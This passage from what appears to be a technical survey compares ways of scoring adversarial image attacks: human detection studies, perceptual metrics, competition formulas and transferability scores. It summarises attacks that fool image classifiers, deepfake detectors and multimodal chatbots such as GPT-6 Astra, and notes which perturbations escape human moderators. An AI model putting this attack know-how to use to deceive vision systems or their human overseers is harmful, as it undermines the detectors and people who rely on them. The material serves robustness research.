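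The perturbations may also look different from those of typical transfer attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues computed each one against a classifier trained to resist the kind of attack that produced it, whereas most transfer attacks use an ordinary surrogate.

Sentinel pairs catch only some careless viewers. They miss anyone who clicks "same" every time, which never causes a false alarm but lowers the detection rate. Since viewers called 75% of the strongest recolourings different, at most a quarter of the answers on those pairs could have come from such viewers. A better check would also include pairs that are obviously different.

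Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, included both kinds of check in a trial on Mechanical Turk. Across 200 questionnaires, workers answered "different" about half the time for both identical and completely different pairs, so their answers were close to random. The team then recruited computer science students at three institutions instead, and collected 30,369 judgements in 1,526 responses.

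The study covers 20 attacks in 23 settings, but only half of the attacks use adversarial examples like those from transfer attacks. The others are backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with the model beforehand so that a trigger, such as a small sticker, makes it give the wrong label. Many triggers are conspicuous, so the averages over all attacks are a poor guide to ordinary perturbations. The images came from six collections, including ImageNet and sets of tiny pictures of digits and traffic signs.

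In the first of three experiments, students saw the original and altered pictures side by side. They called 75.9% of the altered pictures different, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. For adversarial examples made of noise, most of them with a budget of 8/255, the average detection rate was 62.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues found a much lower rate, 39%, at the same budget and with a similar false-alarm rate. The 62.0% average is higher even though it includes attacks that look for the smallest change that works. Students detected only 23.3% of the pictures altered by one of these, the Carlini and Wagner attack.

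The side-by-side view probably explains part of the gap, and the small, simple pictures may explain more of it. The students spent a median of only 91 seconds on 20 pairs, or about four and a half seconds per pair.

### When the original is missing

In the second experiment, students saw three clean pictures from the same collection for reference and then judged 20 others one at a time. In the third, they had no reference pictures. The table gives the rates over all attacks.

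| What viewers could compare with | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three clean pictures from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Taking away the reference pictures raised the detection rate. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that this disproves the common belief that altered images easily escape people who don't know the data set. They note that viewers also became more aggressive and made more false alarms, but give this little weight. The false-alarm rate almost doubled, and d′ fell from about 1.5 to 1.2. Viewers without references flagged more pictures, both altered and clean, but were worse at telling the two apart, which is what the belief predicts. These d′ values are rough because they pool many viewers, attacks and kinds of picture.

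Most of the false alarms came from some of the image collections. In one collection of digits on coloured backgrounds, viewers flagged 30.3% of the clean pictures when they had reference images and 48.8% when they didn't. For ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5% in all three experiments. People seem to know what an ordinary photograph looks like, so a high detection rate on photographs is less likely to result from viewers flagging images indiscriminately.

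How much the original helps viewers detect a change depends on the kind of change. Viewers detected a backdoor that applies an Instagram filter to the whole picture 98.6% of the time when they could compare it with the original. Without the original, they detected it only 33% to 39% of the time, since a filtered photograph looks normal by itself. Noise is easier to notice without the original. Detection of the noise-based adversarial examples fell only from 62.0% to 49.4% when viewers had reference pictures but not the original.

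Noise was also harder to spot in ImageNet's more complex photographs than in simple pictures with clean backgrounds, as expected from masking. A study that uses mostly plain pictures will therefore overstate how conspicuous noise attacks are in busy photographs.

### Which metrics agree with people

*Hide and Seek* also reports, for each of 24 metrics, the rank correlation between the attacks' average scores and their detection rates. In the table, a higher number always means better agreement with people. The last column covers only the 12 attacks that spread noise over the whole picture, which most resemble transfer attacks.

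| Metric | With the original, all attacks | Without references, all attacks | Without references, noise attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

When viewers had the original, PSNR matched their judgments about as well as any other metric. Agreement dropped for every metric in the table when viewers didn't have the original, which is unsurprising because all of these metrics use it. For example, the Instagram filter has the worst PSNR of all the attacks but fooled most viewers.

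The L-infinity norm's correlation of 0.04 shows that the budget is almost no help in predicting which of these attacks people will notice. Many of the noise attacks had the same budget, so the correlation doesn't rule out that the budget affects visibility. The other four metrics are too close to rank from 12 attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a stronger result for LPIPS, whose average score for each attack and limit correlated at 0.94 with the share of viewers who noticed a difference. They used LPIPS without the weights learned from human judgements, so the agreement came entirely from the features of a classifier, AlexNet. Even a network with random weights matched people's judgements better than the L2 norm did.

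In both studies, viewers could compare the altered picture with the original, but LPIPS clearly beat the L2 norm in only one. The choice of attacks may be the reason. Two of the seven attacks in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues shift pixels or recolour the picture, and pixel norms are poorly suited to such changes. The 0.94 also describes averages over many images, and the study deliberately varied the strength of each attack, so it is much weaker evidence that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph, or which of two attacks with the same budget is easier to see.

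Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected ratings for individual images in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They used 12 attacks to make 10,586 altered versions of 400 photographs, and 15 people rated each version. The 60 raters, aged 22 to 30, worked in a laboratory with identical monitors, and each rated about 2,600 images. About two fifths of the raters knew nothing about adversarial attacks beforehand.

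Raters first compare the original and altered images side by side for five seconds. If they see a difference, they rate how annoying it is from 0 (very annoying) to just under 80 (perceptible but not annoying). If they see none, they open a grey map of the differences, amplified 5 times, and increase the amplification until something appears. A perturbation that appears at 5 times scores 80, and one that stays hidden at 20 times scores 100.

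Most of the images that scored 80 or more came from Carlini and Wagner's attack and from FGSM with a budget of about 1.3/255, which is much smaller than any of the usual budgets for transfer attacks. One photograph altered by FGSM at about 10/255 had an average score of 33, in the range labelled "annoying".

The table shows how well several metrics predicted the ratings. The linear correlation, unlike the rank correlation, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line.

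| Metric | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| L2 norm | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.292 | 0.657 |

PSNR and the L2 norm rank images of equal size in the same order, but PSNR's logarithmic scale fits the ratings better. The comparison gives no figure for LPIPS.

PSNR can still be badly misleading for individual images. The photograph altered by FGSM had a PSNR of 28.4 dB and a score of 33. Another attack, which slightly distorts the picture's shape, had a worse PSNR of 27.4 dB on the same photograph but a much better score of 58.

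PSNR may also have had an advantage in this test. Raters who open the grey map see a picture of the pixel differences, so their scores will naturally agree with a metric based on those differences. This affects only scores of 80 and above. The ratings also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every pair contained an altered image, always on the right.

The study's own metric, a neural network called A2SM, had a linear correlation of 0.984. The team trained it on ratings of the same 12 attacks but tested it on different photographs. When they trained it only on TID2013, an existing collection of ratings for ordinary distortions, the correlation was 0.873, slightly below PSNR's. Training an older network, AHIQ, on the new ratings raised its correlation from 0.453 to 0.976. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training data rather than A2SM's design.

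Like the metrics that Ghildyal and Liu attacked, A2SM can be manipulated. An additional perturbation of about 1.3/255 raised its scores, which range from 0 to 1, by 0.09 to 0.20 on average. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend it only for judging finished images, since an attack guided by its scores could exploit it.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distance measures with people's judgements of when a change to an image becomes just noticeable. A perfect measure would give the same distance for every image at that point. Pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network features all failed this test. The pixel 3-norm came closest. It cubes the changes, so it gives large ones more weight than the L2 norm does. Even so, its values varied a lot between images.

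Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, published a set of human ratings and used it to test 15 metrics. They state that L0, L2 and L-infinity norms don't correlate with human judgement. The later results suggest that this claim is too broad. The L2 norm is a poor guide to exactly when a change becomes visible, but it ranks stronger and weaker noise fairly well. The case against the L-infinity norm is much stronger.

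### What people see in transfer attacks

Zhao and colleagues also ran a user study of the attacks they had measured at 16/255. They altered ten photographs with each of the 24 attacks, including PGD. For each photograph, they compared every attack with every other attack (276 pairs) and with itself (24 pairs), which made 300 pairs per photograph and 3,000 overall. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples said which picture in a pair had the higher visual quality, or that the two were similar.

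The students rated the images from learned generators lowest. They also found attacks from the same family more alike than attacks from different families. Both results agree with the metrics, on which the generators also ranked among the most visible attacks.

Zhao and colleagues present this as support for their findings on stealthiness, but the students judged quality, not whether they would have noticed an alteration. No pair contained the original photograph. The rankings would look the same whether all 24 attacks were obvious at 16/255 or the best of them passed unnoticed. The students' training also matters, because people who know what adversarial noise looks like may mark down a faint pattern that others would take for camera grain.

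The number of pairs also makes the study look larger than it is. Any two attacks were compared on only ten photographs. If one attack won seven of ten independent comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. The result for the generators is more reliable because it combines many comparisons, but it still depends on the same ten photographs. The study can support a broad statement about families of attacks, but not a precise ranking of all 24.

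Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, asked people whether images had been altered. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, targets chatbots that accept pictures. It alters a photograph so that several surrogate models represent cropped parts of it similarly to a different target picture, and it averages the gradients over several crops at each step.

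In the first study, people saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one. The results are averages over ten groups of viewers.

| Budget | Altered images identified | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |
| 16/255 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.9 |

Zhao, Li and colleagues emphasise that viewers missed 58% of the altered images at 16/255, even though they were looking for perturbations. But the viewers were also quite good at the task, as they hardly ever flagged a clean image. Halving the budget reduced the detection rate by about a third, but it cut d′ by more than half because false alarms also rose. The detection rate alone therefore understates how much the smaller budget helped the attacker.

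Detection rates had a spread of less than 2 points across the ten groups, but that doesn't include variation between photographs. If all groups saw the same 25 altered images, and each perturbation was either obvious to everyone or invisible to everyone, the 42% detection rate would have a standard error of about 10 points.

The conditions also differ from everyday moderation. Half of the images were altered, and viewers knew to look for perturbations. If only one upload in 1,000 were altered, a moderator with the same rates would flag 42 altered images and 1,998 clean ones in every 100,000 uploads, so only about 2% of the flagged images would be altered. A moderator who isn't expecting an attack might also flag far fewer images.

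The second study compared M-Attack-V2 with three other attacks at 16/255: its predecessor, M-Attack; SSA-CWA, which combines two older techniques; and AnyAttack, which relies on large-scale training beforehand. Ten participants each saw ten images from each attack. All 40 images were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed.

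The table also shows each attack's RMSE, converted from the paper's L2 figures, and its success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the main experiments.

| Attack | Images flagged | RMSE | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14.5 | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 | 11% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 11.2 | 60% |
| M-Attack | 30% | 9.2 | 40% |

These percentages aren't detection rates, because each participant had to flag exactly 20 of 40 images whether they noticed every perturbation or none. The four percentages must therefore average 50%. M-Attack's 30% means only that its images seldom looked worse than the others. If a more visible attack had replaced AnyAttack, M-Attack's share might have been lower without any change to its images.

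The study is more useful as a ranking. AnyAttack's images stood out far more than the others, and the gap is too large to attribute to the small number of participants. The 2-point difference between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 is well within the noise. That fits the researchers' conclusion that the two are equally visible, but a study with ten participants can't rule out a difference of several points.

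RMSE explains only part of the ranking. People most often flagged the two attacks that changed the images most, but they flagged SSA-CWA much less often than AnyAttack, even though SSA-CWA changed the images slightly more. M-Attack-V2 had an RMSE about 22% higher than M-Attack's, with no clear effect on how often people flagged the images. Equal caps and equal RMSE would therefore not have made AnyAttack and SSA-CWA equally visible, although some of the gap could come from the photographs if each attack used different ones.

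A stronger attack can be harder to see. M-Attack-V2 fooled GPT-6 Astra more than twice as often as AnyAttack did, but people picked it out less than half as often.

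## Scores that include distortion

A success rate under a single norm budget measures how often an attack works, but not how much it changes the image. Researchers have tried to include distortion by plotting success against it, giving less weight to successes that need larger changes, and scaling each perturbation until it is just large enough to fool the target model.

### Clipping strong attacks to many radii

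Petrov and Hospedales (2019) argue in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that testing attacks at a few fixed thresholds is awkward because different attacks need very different amounts of distortion to succeed. On one sample image, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, first succeeded at a normalised mean squared change of 0.000008. An attack that lowers contrast first succeeded at 0.095, about 12,000 times as much.

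Petrov and Hospedales therefore ran each attack with deliberately heavy settings. FGSM had a budget of 100, the iterative version took 100 steps of 1, and Carlini and Wagner's attack had a high learning rate. The attacks fooled their own surrogates on at least about 98% of the images. Petrov and Hospedales then clipped every colour value to within a set radius of its original value and rounded it to a whole number. They measured the accuracy of seven classifiers on the resulting images, for radii from 0 to 150 in steps of 5.

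The classifiers were two VGG networks, three from the Inception family, and an ensemble of each group. The test used 496 photographs from five ImageNet classes, and all five networks had classified each one correctly with at least 98% confidence. Rounding pixel values matters for very small perturbations because common image formats can't store a change of a third of a step. An attack that works on unrounded values may stop working once the attacker saves the picture.

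The table shows the share of images misclassified at several radii, averaged over the classifiers. Each column uses one surrogate, which is also one of the targets.

| Clipping radius | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
| 40 | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

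The three attacks are tied at a radius of 10. The iterative attack leads by 10 points at 30 but no longer leads at 70. The best surrogate can also depend on the radius. For the iterative attack, the VGG ensemble was the best surrogate at small radii, but at larger ones the attack converged on it too quickly to change the images enough to fool the Inception networks.

Petrov and Hospedales then replaced the radius on the horizontal axis with the average SSIM of the clipped images. The new plots agreed with the old ones but showed more pronounced differences in performance. They had also tried the Inception Score, a measure designed for image generators, but it followed no pattern as the radius grew, even though the noise visibly increased.

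Plotting the results against SSIM instead of radius was unlikely to overturn them. For any one attack and surrogate, a larger radius gives a lower SSIM, so changing the axis only stretches or squeezes the curve. Curves for different attacks could still have moved relative to each other, but clipping makes the perturbations more alike. For example, if the iterative attack has changed one value by 40 and another by 12, clipping to a radius of 10 reduces both changes to 10. Petrov and Hospedales attribute the agreement between the two measures to the uniform range of the pixel changes. They expect SSIM to make more difference for attacks on one pixel or a small area, and they consider it a weak measure for attacks that rotate or rescale the image.

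Clipping also changes the attack being tested, except with FGSM, where clipping a change of 100 to 10 gives the same image as running the attack with a budget of 10. An iterative attack with a budget of 10 calculates its gradients on images close to the original, but the clipped version calculates them on images that may be much further away. For iterative attacks, the curve therefore shows the effect of clipping a larger change, which may do better or worse than running the same attack at the smaller budget.

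### Rewarding smaller changes

A curve doesn't always produce a winner, so some researchers reduce success and distortion to a single number. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, multiply each success by a reward that falls as the distortion grows:

S = (1/N) Σ [g(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] · R(D(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)).

The bracket is 1 if the target g mislabels the altered image and 0 otherwise. D measures the distortion and R is the reward. The score equals the success rate times the average reward of the successful images. Liu, Zhang and Zhang use R = 1/ε for attacks with a pixel budget, so a success at 8/255 has twice the reward of one at 16/255.

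Their own attack sets a separate budget for each photograph. They divide the available models into a training group, which supplies the gradients, and a validation group. The attack starts with a budget of 4 and raises it in steps of 4 up to 20, stopping as soon as the validation models give the correct label a probability below a set threshold. An image that is easy to attack therefore gets a small perturbation, and the attacker doesn't have to query the target model to check whether the attack worked.

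They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target. The baseline combined DI, TI and momentum at one fixed budget. At the budget that gave it the best score, it succeeded on 63.9% of the images with an average reward of 0.1147, for a score of 0.0733. The version with a budget for each image succeeded on 69.4% with an average reward of 0.1358, for a score of 0.0942. When they matched the average reward at 0.115, the new version's success rate was 16.1 points higher. (They did choose its threshold by checking which value scored best on the target, so a real attacker might do slightly worse.)

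Liu, Zhang and Zhang chose 1/ε because images with smaller budgets look much better. That is a good reason to reward a smaller ε, but many other functions also decrease as ε grows, and using one of them can change which attack wins.

Suppose attack A fools 80% of images at a budget of 16 and attack B fools 50% at a budget of 8.

| Reward | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ε | 0.80 × 1/16 = 0.050 | 0.50 × 1/8 = 0.0625 | B |
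| 1 − ε/32 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.400 | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 | A |

Only the ratio of the two rewards matters. A wins if a success at ε = 16 is worth more than 62.5% (50/80) of a success at ε = 8. It is worth 50% with 1/ε, so A loses, and 67% with the straight line, so A wins. The attacks are the same in both rows, so the choice of reward function partly determines the winner.

The 1/ε reward also strongly favors tiny changes. An attack that fooled only 10% of the images at a budget of 1 would score 0.10, higher than the 69.4% attack.

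The average reward also favours varied budgets. If half of an attack's successes use a budget of 4 and half use 20, the average reward is (0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 0.15. A fixed budget of 6.7 would give the same reward, but the average budget here is 12. The baseline's reward of 0.1147 corresponds to a fixed budget of about 8.7. The new attack could therefore have a higher reward than the baseline and also a larger average budget, depending on how its budgets were spread.

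Choosing D is no easier. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), which notes the lack of consensus on imperceptibility metrics, varied a step-size setting in the MDCSMI attack. Success levelled off at about 47% once the setting exceeded 2. Raising the setting improved every visibility metric tested except FID and the largest pixel change. A score that used FID for D could therefore favour a different version of the attack from a score that used one of the metrics that improved.

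### How competitions have scored attacks

Competitions can't avoid these choices, because they have to rank the entrants. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, held that year in connection with the computer-vision conference CVPR. The rules had no pixel cap. Teams altered ImageNet photographs offline to fool models that they couldn't inspect, and in the first two stages a program scored the results:

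score = 100 × success rate × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(L − 0.2)).

L is the LPIPS, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. An LPIPS of up to 0.2 did not lower the score, while an FID of 200 or an LPIPS of 0.7 reduced it to zero.

This formula would have treated some of the attacks measured by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255 very differently. CDA, the most successful attack against ViT, would have scored zero because of its FID of 1,099. For PGD and DI, whose LPIPS was below 0.2, only the FID term would have mattered, taking 9% off PGD's score and 18% off DI's. If FID partly measures how badly an attack confuses Inception, then the formula charges a successful attack for its success. (The competition calculated LPIPS with VGG, and Zhao and colleagues used AlexNet, so the LPIPS values might not carry over exactly.)

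In the final stage, each team handed in its program, and the organisers ran it on 5,000 new photographs. When an altered image fooled the target, five people compared it with the original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. Five people also rated its quality from 1 to 5. The image earned nothing if the majority thought its meaning had changed, and otherwise earned its average rating divided by 5. A team could earn at most 5,000 points.

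Dividing a team's points by 1,000 times its success rate gives the average quality of its successful images, counting each image whose meaning had changed as zero. Some figures in the last two columns come from this calculation.

| Team | Machine score, second stage | Final score from people | Success, final stage | Average quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 74.9 | 2,210 | about 78% | 2.85 |
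| GoodAdv | 57.3 | 2,114 | about 92% or more | 2.3 or less |
| DemiguiseWoo | 63.3 | 1,861 | not reported | not reported |
| Advers | 66.3 | 1,816 | 95.5% | 1.90 |
| fangzheng00 | 56.4 | 1,805 | 78.4% | 2.30 |

The winning team, AdvRandom (Liu, Zhang and Zhang), used their attack that picks a budget for each image, here from seven values between 4 and 64. Its success rate was about the same as that of fangzheng00, which used a fixed cap of 16, but its images looked better. Advers allowed changes of up to 32, and its success rate was 17 percentage points higher than fangzheng00's. The loss of image quality cancelled nearly all of that gain, and the two teams finished 11 points apart. Their methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raising the cap from 16 to 32.

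Of these five teams, GoodAdv had the second-lowest machine score but finished second. Chen, Mao and colleagues credit the good visual quality of its images, but a higher success rate may be another reason. The winners' account puts the runner-up's average quality at 2.3, so GoodAdv's can't have been higher. To reach 2,114 points, it must therefore have fooled the target on roughly 92% of the images, up from 76% in the second stage. The change in rank therefore doesn't show that human ratings of GoodAdv's images conflicted with their FID and LPIPS scores.

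Human scoring still depends on a reward function, and this one is lenient toward distortion. An image that fools the target and keeps its meaning earns a fifth of a point even with the lowest quality rating, while a flawless image that fails to fool the target earns nothing. Even the winner's average rating of 2.85 is slightly below the middle rating, which the rules describe as "so so".

A 2025 competition to fool deepfake detectors, which try to recognise AI-generated pictures, used a simpler formula. All the images were fakes, and an attack succeeded when a detector labelled one as real. Each success earned a score equal to the SSIM between the altered and original fakes, and the organisers added up these scores over all images and detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 teams took part and that the top three scored 2,740,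 2,709 and 2,679.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), who won the competition, give figures in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* that show how the pixel budget affects such a score. They ran a conventional attack from a ResNet-50 surrogate against DenseNet-121 at three budgets. Their own attack, which has no pixel budget, converts the picture into the compressed code that an image generator uses, changes the code slightly and turns it back into a picture. The last column is the product of the averages, so it only approximates the competition's score.

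| Attack | Success | SSIM | Success × SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.863 | 4.5% |
| Conventional, 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.788 | 12.1% |
| Conventional, 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.603 | 26.2% |
| Pei and colleagues | 100% | 0.781 | 78.1% |

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers the SSIM by less than a quarter but almost triples the success rate. A 31% relative increase in success would have been enough to offset the drop in SSIM. An SSIM-weighted score can therefore give attackers an incentive to use larger budgets. The winning attack, however, had about the same SSIM as the conventional attack at 8/255 and succeeded more than six times as often.

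IPLAB's 2026 competition, *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, uses a new formula that combines SSIM, LPIPS and attack success, with a weighting constant of 0.5. Before running the detectors, the organisers also compress the altered images and process them as a social network might. The winning score of 5,562 can't be compared with the previous year's 2,740.

An earlier contest, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, used distortion itself as the score instead of a reward function. Each attack searched for the smallest perturbation that worked, and its score was the median L2 distance over all the images. If an attack failed on an image, it was assigned the distance between that image and a plain grey one. Attackers could query the target up to 1,000 times per image, so these weren't pure transfer attacks.

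The median can be low even when an attack fails on almost half of the images. For example, an attack that needs a distance of 2.0 on 51% of the images and fails on the other 49% would beat one that needs 2.1 on every image.

### Scaling each perturbation until it works

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, use the whole curve of attack success against distortion. They argue that success alone can mislead when surrogates differ in strength. Fooling a strong surrogate takes a large perturbation, which will fool almost any weaker model even if its direction suits that model poorly.

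They therefore separate the direction of a perturbation from its size. The attack runs on the surrogate as usual, and they rescale the finished perturbation to an RMSE of 1, which gives a direction u. They then add multiples of u to the photograph until the target gives a wrong label:

d = min{δ : the target misclassifies x + δu}.

Because u has an RMSE of 1, d is the RMSE of the smallest perturbation in that direction that fools the classifier. Measuring d for every image gives a curve P(D), the share of images on which the attack can succeed with an RMSE below D.

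Suppose that, under a cap of 16, PGD produces a perturbation with an RMSE of 7 and FGSM produces one with an RMSE of 16. The target would misclassify the image at an RMSE of 9 in PGD's direction and 12 in FGSM's. With equal budgets, FGSM succeeds and PGD fails, although PGD found the better direction. Scaling each perturbation until it fools the target reverses the result, because PGD then needs the smaller RMSE. This removes the effect of size, but it also raises PGD's largest change above 20, so the equal cap no longer holds.

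The curve needs reference points, because some targets are easier to fool than others. Maho and colleagues use a white-box attack on the target as the upper reference. The lower one is a query-based attack, which sees only the target's labels and adjusts the image by trial and error. The transferability score places the transfer attack between them:

T = ∫₀^∞ [P(u) − P_query(u)] du / ∫₀^∞ [P_white(u) − P_query(u)] du,

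where u now stands for distortion. A score of 1 means that the transfer attack does as well as the white-box attack, and 0 means that it does only as well as the query-based one. If it does worse, the score is negative.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The area between two such curves is the difference between the average distortions, so

T = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_white),

where each D is an average over the images. If the white-box attack needs an RMSE of 1 on average, the query-based attack 11 and the transfer attack 6, the score is (11 − 6)/(11 − 1) = 0.5.

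### Results for 48 models

Maho and colleagues used 48 ImageNet models, each as both surrogate and target, and 100 photographs that all 48 classified correctly. They tested three transfer attacks, DI (described earlier), TAIG and DWP. TAIG averages gradients over a series of modified images, and DWP attacks several versions of the surrogate, each with some of its connections removed. For the averages below, they left out surrogates with an architecture similar to the target's.

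For one target, the small vision model CoaT-Lite, the white-box attack needed an RMSE of 0.19 to fool the model on half the images, and the query-based attack needed 9.7. With a surrogate picked at random, DI had an almost 50% chance of doing worse than the query-based attack. The table gives the average scores over all targets.

| Surrogate | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
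| One per image, chosen without querying the target | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| One per image, chosen with 200 queries | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| The best one for each image | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Three together, at random | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| The best three together | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The negative averages describe an attacker who picks one surrogate at random, which few attackers would do. An attacker who has several models can try each perturbation on the others and keep the one that needs the least distortion. This raises DI's score from −0.16 to 0.38 without querying the target. Attacking three random surrogates at once scores 0.43. Maho and colleagues conclude from the negative averages that transfer attacks are much less of a threat than people assume, but the averages are mainly a reason not to rely on a single arbitrary surrogate, as many comparisons of attacks do.

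They also ran ordinary white-box attacks on a surrogate and scaled the results in the same way. With the best surrogate for each image, the BP attack scored 0.27 and DI scored 0.52. In their full results, PGD and iterative FGSM scored 0.29 and DeepFool scored 0.03. Every perturbation was scaled to be just large enough to work, so size can't explain the gap between these attacks and DI. This supports the earlier evidence that DI's advantage over PGD comes from the direction of its changes.

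DeepFool and BP beat DI on images that needed only a small distortion, but DI was much better on images that needed more. This crossover would show in the curve but not in a single score.

The pixel budget ε hardly matters in this procedure. Maho and colleagues ran the transfer attacks with several values of ε and found that each attack's success rates at equal distortion were similar. This suggests that the budget mainly affects the size of the perturbation and has much less effect on its direction.

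### A few difficult images can decide the score

Since the score depends on averages, a few very large distortions can outweigh the rest. Suppose the reference values are the same as before, 1 for the white-box attack and 11 for the query-based attack, on each of 100 images, and a transfer attack needs an RMSE of 5 on 90 images and 100 on the other ten. The transfer attack needs less distortion than the query-based attack on 90% of the images, but its average RMSE is 14.5 and its score is −0.35.

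Distortions of that size do occur. In two examples from Maho and colleagues, the distortion was 35.9 and 33.3 with a random surrogate, and 87.8 and 128.7 with the worst surrogates. An attack with a cap of 16/255 can't have an RMSE above 16, so all four would count as failures in an ordinary test. If everything above 16 counted as 16, the invented attack's average would be 6.1 and its score would rise from −0.35 to 0.49. Maho and colleagues don't report how much of their negative average comes from such images.

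Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) limit the range in *AttackBench*, a comparison of white-box attacks. They object that a success rate at one budget says nothing about other budgets. Their score also uses the area under a curve, but the curve shows the share of images the model still gets right as the allowed distortion grows. For each image, they take the smallest distortion that any of the attacks in the benchmark found, and together these form the curve of an ideal attack. With A for an area, ρ for the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ for the distortion at which the ideal attack has fooled the model on everything, the score is

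ξ = (ρε₀ − A_attack) / (ρε₀ − A_ideal).

An attack scores 1 if it matches the ideal on every image and 0 if it never succeeds below ε₀. The area is measured only up to ε₀, so an image that needs ten times that distortion lowers the score no more than one that needs slightly more than ε₀. However, the score depends on the other attacks in the benchmark. When someone adds a better attack, the ideal curve moves and the older attacks' scores fall.

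### Queries and visibility

An attacker needs access to the target to find the exact distortion at which it misclassifies an image. Maho and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies this distortion, and they say an attacker could get a good estimate with a few queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on models the attacker can't inspect, treats attackers with and without query access as separate cases. For instance, someone who sends malware to a victim may be unable to test it on the victim's detector first.

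An attacker who can't query the target has to choose the perturbation's size in advance. If the target starts to misclassify one photograph at an RMSE of 6 and another at 14, a perturbation of 10 fails on the second and distorts the first more than necessary. The transferability score ignores both the failure and the extra distortion, so it describes the best result a direction could achieve. Liu, Zhang and Zhang's validation models are one way to estimate the size without querying the target, but the estimate is sometimes wrong.

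The lower reference point is also quite hard to beat. Maho and colleagues ran three query-based attacks with 2,000 queries each and kept the smallest distortion for every image. A transfer attack with a score of −0.16 did worse than the best of these three attacks, which could query the target a combined 6,000 times. It may still be the better choice against a service that detects repeated queries, or the only choice when the attacker has one attempt.

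RMSE is also only a rough guide to visibility, so two directions can get the same score even if one is much easier to see. Researchers could keep the scaling procedure and measure LPIPS at the scale where the attack first succeeds against the target, or have people judge the images at that scale. The curve would then compare how visible each attack has to be to work, and it might rank the attacks differently.

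## Comparing attacks at equal success

Rescaling a finished perturbation gives each photograph its own perturbation size. Researchers can instead run the ordinary attack, with one pixel budget for every photograph, and repeat the test at many budgets. They can then compare two attacks at the budgets where each fools the target on, say, half of the photographs, even if one needs 20/255 and the other only 8/255.

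In 2017, Dong and colleagues argued that attacks with momentum reach a required success rate with a smaller norm budget. But they compared only the budgets, and a smaller budget doesn't always mean a less visible change.

### Sweeping epsilon

To sweep epsilon, a researcher picks a list of budgets, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255, and runs the attack from scratch at each one on the same photographs. Each run's success rate and average distortion give one point on a graph, with distortion on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical axis. These points form the attack's success-distortion curve. Each perceptual metric needs its own graph because different metrics give different distortion values for the same images.

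Readers can use the graph to compare attacks at equal success or at equal distortion. A horizontal line at 50% success crosses each curve at the distortion that attack needs to fool the target half the time, and a vertical line at an LPIPS of 0.10 crosses each curve at that attack's success rate at that distortion. If a line crosses a curve between two tested budgets, the researcher can interpolate or test another budget.

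The step size has to change with the budget. Ten steps of 1.6 can't move a colour value by more than 16, so raising the budget to 32 without changing the steps would have no effect. The usual rule sets the step size to ε/T for T steps, so the steps can add up to the full budget.

The number of steps also affects the success rate. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, the plain iterative attack at 16/255 fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of images after two steps but only 15.5% after 20. Running an attack for the wrong number of steps can therefore give it a poor curve.

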